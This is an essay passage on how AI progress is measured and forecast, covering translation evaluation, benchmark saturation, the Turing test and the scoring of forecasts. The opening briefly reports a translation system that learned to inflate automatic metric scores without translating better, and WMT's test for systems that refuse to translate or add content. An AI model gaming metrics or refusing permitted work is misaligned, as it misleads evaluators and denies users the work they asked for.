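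Automatic scores misled people in 2025, much as BLEU had in 2005. A system called Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first on automatic measures in all but one language pair, but human raters placed it well below the best systems in many pairs. Its developers had trained it to score well on similar measures, so it had partly learned to raise its scores without translating better.

### What the 2026 evaluation asks for

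The standard rose again in 2026. WMT (2026) announced that each text would come with instructions, such as to write formally, use the terms in a glossary or preserve a web page's formatting, and that failing to follow them would count as a translation error. The organisers also added languages with few speakers, such as Ladin, Ligurian and Northern Sámi. According to the conference programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26*, one group built a test for systems that refuse to translate a text or add material that is not in it. The programs of the 1960s did not have these faults.

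The older tests no longer distinguish the best systems from one another. *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Berard and colleagues, 2026), which describes a model from the company Cohere, calls a test set based on WMT's 2024 texts mostly "solved" and significantly easier than the 2026 test set.

WMT also changed the human translations it compared machines with. Tom Kocmi, who led the evaluation, said on SlatorPod's *AI Translation State of the Art with Tom Kocmi and Alon Lavie* that the human translators in 2025 had to work without machine help and suffered from fatigue and time pressure. For 2026 the organisers encouraged translators to start from machine output, and planned to have no human translation for many languages.

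*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (Ahrii Kim, Chanjun Park and Seong-heum Kim, 2026), an early analysis of the 2026 data, used a language model to score the entries. Human post-editing of machine output had the best average rank of any entry, 1.3, while human translation from scratch averaged 13.3. The two kinds of human translation did not cover all the same languages, and the ranking is automatic, so it could be wrong in the same way as the 2025 ranking. If human raters agree with it, the best translation still involves a person, who corrects a machine's draft instead of translating from scratch.

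### Translators' work and pay

Many professional translators already work this way, and clients usually pay less per word for post-editing than for translation from scratch. Whether a translator gains depends on how the discount compares with the time saved. Suppose she earned 10 cents a word for translating from scratch and now earns 6 cents for post-editing, which she does 1.4 times as fast. Her client saves 40%, and she earns 16% less per hour. She would have to post-edit 1.67 times as fast as she translates from scratch to earn the same hourly income as before.

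In an early 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British trade union for writers, illustrators and translators, 36% of translators said they had already lost work because of generative AI, and 43% said it had reduced the value of their income. The respondents were union members who chose to answer and judged the cause themselves, so the percentages may not hold for all translators.

The economists Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes instead used employment records to compare parts of the United States where people took up Google Translate at different rates. They found that translators' employment grew more slowly where more people used it. In 2025, they estimated that there would have been about 28,000 more translators' jobs by 2023 without machine translation. Much of the period they studied came before large language models, when machine translation was far worse than it is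 now. Machine translation could therefore replace some paid work long before it matched a professional, because some clients had been paying for more quality than they needed.

Clients who need a reliable machine translation still have to pay someone to check it. The developers of the translation system AIDA Agents reported in the European Association for Machine Translation's *Proceedings of the 26th Annual Conference* that 70% to 98% of segments in an industrial test were ready to publish without post-editing. At those rates, 20 to 300 segments in a 1,000-segment manual would need changes, and unless the system can flag them, an editor has to read all 1,000.

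### The survey's forecast for translation

In 2016 AI Impacts asked AI researchers when a machine would translate about as well as a person who is fluent in both languages but has no training as a translator. The question covered most types of text and most popular languages. The median answer was eight years, or 2024.

This standard is lower than the one in the parity dispute, and machines have very probably met it. Microsoft's 2018 system did better than non-professionals on Chinese–English news, though only on single sentences. By 2025, on texts chosen to be difficult, the best systems scored higher than professional translators in Russian, Chinese and German, matched them in Korean, and scored a few points lower in Japanese and Egyptian Arabic. An untrained bilingual would probably have done worse than the professionals in all of these languages.

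The exact year is harder to establish, because WMT compares machines with professional translators and nobody seems to have run the survey's own test, which would compare them with untrained bilinguals on many kinds of text. The evidence suggests a date within a year or two of 2024, which makes this forecast much more accurate than Dostert's. Results for Icelandic and Maasai don't weaken the forecast, since the question was about popular languages.

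The forecast would not have helped anyone decide when to start using machine translation. Scientists at Oak Ridge found it useful 60 years before the forecast date, and web users did about 27 years before it.

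## Why achieved progress stops being counted

A forecast can come true without making AI seem more advanced, because people may have changed their standard by then. Someone who says in 2026 that machine translation is barely better than last year is now comparing it with the systems of 2025 instead of those of 2016. Someone who says that translating never took intelligence has stopped counting it as a sign of intelligence. The test can also change, as it did when the organisers of WMT switched to harder texts after systems did well on easier ones.

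All three changes can make past progress look smaller, and any of them can be reasonable, but each needs a different check. We can use old scores to measure how far the comparison point has moved, but not to decide what counts as intelligence or whether a test's organisers had good reason to drop it.

### Shifting baselines

The idea of a shifting baseline comes from fisheries science. In *Anecdotes and the Shifting Baseline Syndrome of Fisheries* (1995), the biologist Daniel Pauly argued that each generation of fisheries scientists treats the stocks at the start of its career as normal. The next generation starts with fewer fish and does the same, so nobody notices the full decline. Pauly cited a colleague's grandfather, who was annoyed in the 1920s by bluefin tuna getting tangled in his mackerel nets off Denmark. Pauly wanted scientists to use such anecdotes to recover the earlier baseline.

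Because AI capability has been rising, the same habit makes people underestimate gains rather than losses. The baseline also moves much faster. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, for about a year. After another model overtook it in February 2024, the lead changed hands 17 times, and the median leader lasted about seven weeks. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. At that pace, a model that overtakes a seven-week-old leader improves on it by only about two points.

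### The reception of GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, 29 months after GPT-4. *New Scientist* reported that its "modest gains" suggested AI progress was slowing, and the *Financial Times* asked whether AI was "hitting a wall". Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* objected that critics had compared GPT-4 with much older technology but were comparing GPT-5 with rivals a few months old.

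| GPT-5 compared with | Released earlier by | Gain on the index | Gain in 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 29 months | 24.2 points | 25× |
| o3 | 4 months | 3.2 points | 1.5× |
| o3-pro | 2 months | 1.3 points | – |
| Grok 4 | 1 month | 2.6 points | 1.2× |

GPT-5's gain over GPT-4 was about 19 times its gain over o3-pro, another OpenAI model. GPT-5's score of 150 falls within the interval for o3-pro's score, 146.9 to 153.7, so the index can't establish that GPT-5 was better than o3-pro.

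Dividing by time removes most of the contrast, since GPT-5 improved on both GPT-4 and o3 by about 10 points a year. The critics had some support, though, because at the 15 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for this period, GPT-5 should have beaten o3 by nearly 5 points instead of 3.2. The uncertainty in o3's score could account for the shortfall.

The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 astonished many users in 2023, but it was only about 7 points on the same index. GPT-5's gain over GPT-4 would then be more than three times as large, although the older models' scores are very uncertain and a point may not represent the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. Epoch AI calculates that the earlier jump was larger when measured by time horizon, with GPT-4's 36 times GPT-3's and GPT-5's 25 times GPT-4's. METR's later revisions to the GPT-4 and GPT-5 estimates raise the 25-fold increase to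 about 60-fold.

The choice of benchmark can also make progress appear to slow. Alex Wilkins, who wrote the *New Scientist* article, told Obsolete that one of the tests he had in mind was MMLU, a test of general knowledge on which GPT-3 scored 44%, GPT-4 scored 86% and GPT-5 only a few points more. GPT-4's score left room for a gain of at most 14 points, so MMLU could not have shown another jump of 42. Epoch AI's comparison has the opposite bias, because it favoured benchmarks on which the earlier model had scored poorly, leaving the most room for improvement. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 solved 2.8% of the problems and GPT-5 solved 65%.

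Comparing GPT-5 with its latest rivals was still sensible for some purposes, such as deciding which model to pay for. Wildeford's *GPT-5* found the model roughly level with Gemini and Grok on difficult science questions and no better than Grok 4 on a test of abstract puzzles. Suppose a task takes a customer 60 minutes by hand, 40 with her current model and 38 with the new one. Switching saves her two minutes, so she may not bother. But someone asking whether AI has become useful for the task should compare the 38 minutes with the original 60, a saving of 22.

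### "Whatever machines haven't done yet"

People often describe the shifting definition of AI with a line by the computer scientist Larry Tesler, "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." Douglas Hofstadter printed it as "Tesler's Theorem" in his book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). Hofstadter added that once a machine can perform some mental function, people soon stop regarding that function as essential to real thinking.

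Tesler remembered the line differently. In *CV*, a page on his website, he dates it to about 1970 and words it as "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". He was correcting the record from memory, decades later, but the two versions make different claims. Hofstadter's version is about the name of a research field, and whether people still call a route planner AI doesn't matter much to a forecaster. Tesler's is about what people will give machines credit for. He explained that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so they conclude that anything a machine or an animal can do isn't intelligence.

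Pamela McCorduck described the same pattern in her history of the field, *Machines Who Think* (1979). She wrote that whenever someone got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, critics replied that it wasn't thinking. A historian could check whether critics did this.

Tesler's theorem is harder to test, because any denial that a solved task needs intelligence seems to confirm it, even when the denial is correct. A pocket calculator multiplies faster than any person, but hardly anyone calls it intelligent. People learned from such machines that multiplication doesn't require the other abilities of a person who is good at arithmetic. So when people stop saying that a task needs intelligence, a forecaster can't always attribute the change to wounded pride.

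### Blue dots

The moving category may partly reflect a general habit of judgement. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed 21 Harvard students 1,000 dots ranging from purple to blue, one at a time, and asked whether each was blue. For some students, half the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout. For the others, that share fell after the first 200 dots and reached 6% by the 351st. The second group began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue.

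The effect persisted when the researchers warned students that blue dots would become rarer, and when they asked students to be consistent and offered $10 to the five most consistent. It also appeared when 48 students judged whether faces were threatening, and when participants acted as an ethics board reviewing proposed studies. As clearly unethical proposals became rare, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

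As serious errors in machine translations become rare, an editor might similarly start marking awkward phrases that she once let pass, so her error count would stay level while the translations improved. Nobody in these experiments judged AI, however. And unlike the question of whether a purplish dot is blue, the question of whether a translation has left out the word "not" has a correct answer.

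Tesler's remark fits another of the experiments better, because machine achievements have become more common. When Levari and colleagues raised the share of blue dots from 6% to 50%, students became less likely to call a borderline dot blue. People who see an impressive AI result every week may likewise become harder to impress. But this experiment had only 22 participants, and they judged dots for an hour or so, which is very different from following AI news for years.

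The opposite bias is also possible. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) point out that in visual search, such as looking for a weapon in a bag, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. An editor checking nearly flawless AI-written text might therefore overlook the few remaining mistakes and overrate the system. A forecaster can't tell from the dot experiments alone which way an evaluation of AI is likely to be biased.

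### What people call essentially human

The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin studied how people react to AI. Simmons (2023), in *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI, What Does It Mean to Be Human?*, reports that they became interested when the program AlphaGo was beating the best players of the board game Go. People discussing AlphaGo's wins tended to turn to what AI still couldn't do.

Santoro and Monin listed 20 human attributes. AI partly shares ten of them, such as using logic, using language and remembering things. The researchers considered the other ten distinctively human, including having a sense of humour, being moral and feeling love. A survey of 200 people confirmed that the public saw a much larger gap between humans and AI on the second ten. In the main test, about 800 people read an article about either advances in AI or trees, then rated how essential each attribute was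 to being human.

Participants who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential than those who had read about trees did. But they did not rate logic, language or the other shared attributes as less essential, though the researchers had expected them to. In their summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Santoro and Monin report the same pattern across four experiments with nearly 5,000 participants.

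The paper calls this result "the AI effect", but it supports only part of Tesler's claim. He said that people stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it, whereas these participants still counted logic and gave more weight to love and humour. They were also rating what makes someone human. A person can think love is essential to being human and still accept that a program writes good software.

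In the months before ChatGPT made language models familiar, the participants read a single article and answered immediately afterward. To test whether people change their minds about what requires intelligence, researchers would have to ask them whether a task that no machine can yet do requires it, wait until a machine can do the task, and ask the same people again.

### When a benchmark stops separating models

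Researchers replace tests for a more practical reason. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close together, near the highest score anyone can get, that it no longer shows which is better. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured this for 60 text benchmarks. They calculated

S = e^(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE

Here s₁ and s₅ are the scores of the best and fifth-best models, and SE is the estimated random error in the difference between them. If the difference is small compared with the error, R is near 0 and S is near 1. They call an S of at least 0.7 high saturation, and found it in 29 of the 60 benchmarks.

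That count depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues estimated the error. The random error in a score normally shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, n. They replaced n with √n so that a few enormous benchmarks would not dominate the results. Suppose a test has 10,000 questions, the best model scores 93% and the fifth-best scores 92%. Their method treats the test as having 100 questions, so SE is 3.7 points, R is 0.27 and S is 0.93, which puts the test among the most saturated. With all 10,000 questions, SE is 0.37 points and S is below 0.001. When they used the full n, the benchmarks ranked in much the same order, but only 18% stayed in the same band out of five. The "nearly half" figure is therefore less reliable than the ranking.

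Benchmarks often saturate early. Of those less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. Keeping the test questions private made no measurable difference, though only four of the 60 benchmarks had private questions. When many properties were analyzed together, newer benchmarks and those with more questions were the least saturated.

A high S doesn't show that models have mastered the task. The formula uses only the gap between models, so five models that all score about 40% can produce the same S as five that score about 95%. Akhtar and colleagues call the low-scoring case stagnation but admit that the two cases are often hard to tell apart. Faulty questions can also hold scores down. OpenAI found that SWE-bench Verified rejected some correct programs.

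If the best models get close to the highest score possible on a valid benchmark, they can do the task it measures, and its designers can move on to a harder one. Models will score low on the new benchmark at first, as they once did on MMLU. Anyone who looks only at current benchmarks will therefore always see AI scoring poorly.

### Justified changes and evasions

Three questions help to distinguish a justified change of standard from an evasion:

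1. Did people say beforehand that the old test stood in for something else?
2. Did anyone point out its flaw before a machine passed it?
3. Have the critics fixed the new test, including its pass mark, before seeing how machines do on it?

A critic can fail the second question and still be right, because some flaws become visible only after a system passes the test. The critics of Microsoft's 2018 human parity claim found problems in a result that was already published, but they also ran fairer comparisons that the system could have won. Failing the third question is the hardest to excuse, because no evidence could change the view of someone who rejects every test after a machine passes it and never names one that would count.

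Replacing a test, even for good reason, doesn't change whether a machine passed the old one. A forecast that named the old test came true when a machine passed it, whatever people now think that test measured.

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote in 1958 that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. They were treating chess as a stand-in for intelligence in general. Claude Shannon, who in 1950 had outlined how to program a computer to play chess, saw that success would force people either to accept that machines could think or to narrow their idea of thinking.

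Hofstadter eventually narrowed his idea of what requires thought. In the 1979 book that contains Tesler's Theorem, he guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. After IBM's Deep Blue won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996, Hofstadter said he used to think chess required thought and now realised it didn't. Deep Blue, which could only play chess, won a full match against Kasparov in 1997 by examining about 200 million positions a second.

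This looks like the behaviour Tesler described, but Hofstadter had made a definite claim, and he admitted that Deep Blue had proved it wrong. Since Deep Blue plainly lacked general intelligence, the sensible conclusion was that chess had been a poor test of it. People who then turned to Go also chose their test before computers could pass it. Go programs were weak in 1997, and one astrophysicist told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat people. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, in 2016. Someone who decided only after that match that Go had never mattered would have a weaker case than Hofstadter did.

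In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game, now called the Turing test. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes.

Jones and Bergen (2026) ran this game with nearly 500 people in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, first released in 2025. The results, reported in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, depended on whether the researchers had told the model to play a particular kind of person.

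| System | Interrogators who took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with a persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, with a persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, without a persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, without a persona | 36% |
| ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 21% |

Jones and Bergen required a machine to fool at least half of the interrogators, which is stricter than the 30% implied by Turing's forecast. GPT-4.5 met both standards when given a persona, and met Turing's without one. On this evidence, his forecast came true about 25 years late. Systems also passed as human in a separate run with 15-minute conversations.

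Bergen now says the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". The table supports this, since GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, a far less capable program that followed simple rules. According to Bergen, the successful models won by making mistakes as a person would, not by showing how much they knew.

This change of interpretation does well on the first two questions. Turing presented the game as a substitute for a question he thought too vague, and critics identified its main flaw decades before any machine passed. In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block argued that a machine with no intelligence could in principle pass by looking up stored replies. The researchers who ran the 2025 experiment also report plainly that machines passed.

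Researchers have not settled on a replacement. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) describes a version in which more than 3,800 people each made a single judgement about answers from a person and from GPT-4 or GPT-5, and the models also acted as interrogators. It is designed to study how judges decide, so it doesn't set a new pass mark. A stricter test with a pass mark has existed since 2002, when the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor agreed the rules for a bet on whether a machine would pass by 2029. Their judges interview each candidate for two hours. Anyone who thinks five minutes is too short can use those rules, which the bettors wrote long before GPT-4.5 was tested.

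## How accurate the forecasts have been

Kurzweil and Kapor will be able to settle their bet because they agreed on the date and the test in advance. To score forecasters in general, we also need a full record of their predictions, including the forgotten ones, and a simple rule to compare them with. Someone who predicts every January that no country will use a nuclear weapon that year has been right for decades, but anyone could have matched that record by always predicting that nothing will change.

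Collections of famous wrong predictions can't show how often forecasts are right, because their compilers pick predictions that failed. Many of those predictions also had no date or clear criterion. Lists of successes are selective in the same way. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* describes a search for studies that had checked large sets of forecasts made at least ten years ahead. The search found only a few, all with serious limitations. Open Philanthropy observes that writers more often argue for or against long-range forecasting by listing a few forecasts that look prescient or failed badly.

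### Scoring rules

The most common way to score a probability forecast is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

Forecasters can't improve their expected score by exaggerating or hedging. Suppose a forecaster believes an event is 70% likely. If she says 70%, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Her expected score worsens to 0.30 if she says 100% to sound decisive, and to 0.25 if she says 50% to hedge.

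The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Scores closer to zero are better, and confident mistakes are penalized more heavily than under the Brier score. If an event happens, forecasts of 10% and 1% get similarly bad Brier scores (0.81 and 0.98), but their logarithmic scores are −2.3 and −4.6.

A forecaster's accuracy score means little unless it is compared with the score of a simple rule. The two usual rules are to predict that a quantity will stay where it is and to predict that it will continue its recent trend. Anyone can apply them without knowing the subject, so forecasters who can't beat them have not shown that their knowledge helped.

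### Technology forecasts from 1890 to 2012

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Muehlhauser (2016) reports in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* that a panel of eight experts later judged about 45% of the forecasts accurate. Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates, which Muehlhauser thinks means they expected nearly all the innovations to happen. If they had given each innovation a 92% chance, their Brier score would have been about 0.47, much worse than the 0.25 from giving each a 50% chance.

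It is hard to say whether 45% is a good hit rate. The list included pervasive business use of computers, which came true, and human hibernation for months or years, which didn't. Nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely each item was, so Muehlhauser had no baseline.

Accuracy also varied by field. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) found that about 80% of forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with fewer than half in every other field. In *The future is not what it used to be*, the economist John Kay (1998) argued that anyone who had extended the trends of 1966 would have expected too much of everything except electronics. He added that automated grocery stores had become technically feasible, but people didn't want them.

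Older forecasts were no more accurate. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, checked predictions by Americans and found that less than half had come true or were coming true. Experts in a subject were no more accurate about it than other people. Predictions about a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, which is a reason to expect forecasts of AI's usefulness to be less accurate than forecasts of its capabilities.

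Neither study shows how much lead time matters. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only the method and the lead time had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Forecasts with shorter lead times were more accurate, and quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) reports that experts were better at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were better at predicting when.

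In a project for the US Department of Defense, analysts took 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and checked the accuracy of 1,055 of them. They had to leave out vague forecasts, so the results apply only to definite ones. Six of the eight forecasting methods did better than a random guess.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and domain experts forecast threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Four of those 38 were about how well AI would do on particular tests. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to the actual outcome.

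| Test | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

No single row proves that a group was wrong, because events with a 20% chance should happen a fifth of the time. The four results also weren't independent. Language models improved faster than people expected, which was enough to raise all four scores, so the table is closer to showing one large miss than four. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' forecasts would have implied a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' about 1 in 500.

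Both groups made the opposite mistake about climate technology, expecting more progress than occurred. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines removed 0.01 million. The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters about both technologies, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

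Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters didn't beat either the no-change rule or the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule must have done badly on the AI tests, since even people who forecast an improvement underestimated it.

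The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

The institute had also hoped to learn whose views about distant risks to trust. Forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions barely correlated with how likely they thought such catastrophes were by 2100, so the results don't favour either the worried or the unworried forecasters.

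### Errors that cancel

An earlier tournament on Metaculus shows how an average can hide errors. Open Philanthropy commissioned it in 2019, and 69 of its 111 questions had clear answers by June 2023. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) found no bias across the 69 questions as a whole, but the forecasts were too low for benchmarks and too high for computing power and the number of research papers. Forecasts of economic indicators, such as technology companies' market value, were slightly too high, but that could have been chance.

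Prieto warns against interpreting this simply as capability advancing quickly and impact slowly. Some questions about computing power concerned supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and counts of new papers over six months may depend on conference deadlines. He also found that forecasts made about two years ahead were not clearly less accurate than those made less than a year ahead. This doesn't contradict Fye and colleagues, whose forecasts covered a much wider range of lead times.

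Forecasters in a later survey predicted benchmark results well. The website AI Digest collected forecasts from 421 people at the end of 2024 and the start of 2025. Most had little professional experience, and half of the 421 expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results.

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
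|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored 24% on the benchmark, while the survey was under way. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* shows that the median of the forecasts made before the announcement was for the end of 2025 but was already too low by the end of 2024. People who answered later could start from o3's score.

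People who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast the next year about as accurately as those who expected it later. The first group forecast higher benchmark scores, but someone who thinks benchmarks measure the wrong things can expect both rapid progress on them and a long wait for HLMI. As in the 2022 tournament, short-term accuracy was little help in judging whose long-term forecasts were right.

### Results from LEAP

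LEAP's panel was much more cautious. In late 2025 its median expert expected the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. However, a reader pointed out that 33% meant solving five of 15 problems. Four earlier models had each solved one, but together they had solved three different problems, so the jump between models partly reflects luck on a small test.

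The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon at 80% success also looked too low within weeks. In spring 2026, when the longest horizon was 1.5 hours, the median expert forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours, compared with 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the Anthropic model METR added during the survey had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

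In October 2026, Benjamin Todd compared many of these forecasts with what had happened. He concluded that over the previous 18 months, superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most, experts had underestimated it somewhat less, and AI company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. As a rule of thumb, Todd suggests that what the leaders expected within six months happened in six to 18 months. His own forecasts were also too low. In August 2025 he expected the best FrontierMath score to be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but the best score had reached 94% by September 2026.

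Scoring forecasts before their closing date turns up more underestimates than overestimates, even when the forecasts are unbiased. A model may already have exceeded a December forecast by April, but nobody can be sure that a forecast was too high until the year ends. The FrontierMath result is too large for this bias to explain, and the bias doesn't affect several of the other misses, which concern the end of 2025 and were scored after that date.

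### The mathematics miss

The largest recent error was about mathematics. Researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI's solution to one of these problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, came 21 months later.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. It was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge released 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several checking programs had confirmed the proof.

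One early success doesn't prove a median wrong, since half of the probability lies before it. But the researchers' median was nearly 30 years away, and few people with that median would have given success within two years much chance. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, put the chance of success by the end of 2027 at 7%. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

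Other forecasts look more or less accurate depending on their criteria. In 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reported that the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially assisting in solving, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. That forecast was less pessimistic partly because substantial assistance, which is easier, also counts. The 17 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) had a median of December 2035 for a stricter test, in which an AI must work independently and a peer-reviewed journal must publish the proof. The Riemann proof doesn't meet that standard, because Alpöge guided the search. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he started from a simpler mathematical setting, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

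### Future dates for finished tasks

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the writer Scott Alexander compared how AI researchers answered the same questions about 32 milestones in 2016 and 2022. The 2016 answers looked excellent when he checked them in 2023. Six milestones had come earlier than the median date and six later, and only one result fell outside the researchers' 90% intervals. They had expected AI to beat the best human players at the video game Angry Birds, and it hadn't. A survey can also give future dates for things that AI has already done.

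The 2022 answers were much less accurate. Nine milestones came earlier than the median date and none came later, and eight of the nine fell outside the 90% intervals. Some had happened before the survey. The program Pluribus had beaten leading poker players in 2019, but the median researcher in 2022 didn't expect AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker until 2027.

Respondents may have assumed that nobody would ask about something already done, and so thought the question required more. Alexander tested this explanation with five milestones that ChatGPT reached three months after the survey. Although these were not trick questions, the median forecasts still put the milestones four to ten years away.

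He suggests that many respondents based their dates on how hard a task sounded. A moderately hard task might sound about six years away whenever you ask, so respondents would say 2022 in 2016 and 2028 in 2022. If AI could first do the task in 2023, the first group would be off by one year and the second by five, although both reasoned in the same way. If everyone answered like this, all the dates would have moved six years later between the surveys, whereas they wouldn't have moved at all if everyone had a fixed date in mind and learned nothing new. The median shift was three years.

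By contrast, the forecast date for proving theorems fit for a top mathematics journal moved earlier, from 2066 to 2037. Researchers had therefore noticed some progress there, though not enough. A survey can be accurate just because the number of years its respondents usually expect an advance to take happens to match events, so one accurate round is weak evidence that the next will be accurate.

### Grading "AI 2027"

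In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published "AI 2027", a scenario of how AI might develop month by month until the end of 2027. It contained many numbers, so it can be scored, while most scenarios are too vague for that. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the pace of real events with the pace in the scenario. A pace of 1 means that events moved as fast as in the scenario, and 0.5 means that they moved half as fast.

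OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario appeared. The scenario predicted that the leading company would reach $500 billion two months later, in June 2025, but OpenAI took six months, about a third of the predicted pace. Progress on SWE-bench Verified was also slower than predicted. The scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue, however, was about $20 billion at the end of the year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

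In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo put the overall pace at about 65%. They raised their estimate to about 75% in July, and in August Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 70% to 90%.

These figures depend on several choices. Taking the mean of individual predictions instead of categories would have raised the February estimate to 75%, and taking their median would have raised it to 84%. The time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of the curve the group intended to publish, but 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, which contained an error. The August grading left out the old benchmark predictions, on which the scenario had done badly, so part of the increase may come from grading different questions. The graders had helped write the scenario, though they published their data.

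A pace below 1 also doesn't mean that the group's best guess was too early. The scenario described the single course of events the group considered most likely, but they thought a later date was more likely than not. Todd counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts of the period.

The scenario's largest error was in forecasting public attention, which barely changed on the survey the group had chosen to measure it. In the scenario, China's government also merges the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but there is no sign that this happened.

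### Too slow on capability, too fast on use?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has written that models are becoming more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but more useful only at the slower rate people with long timelines predict. Many benchmark results fit the first claim, although some forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high. Whether the second claim holds depends on how we measure use.

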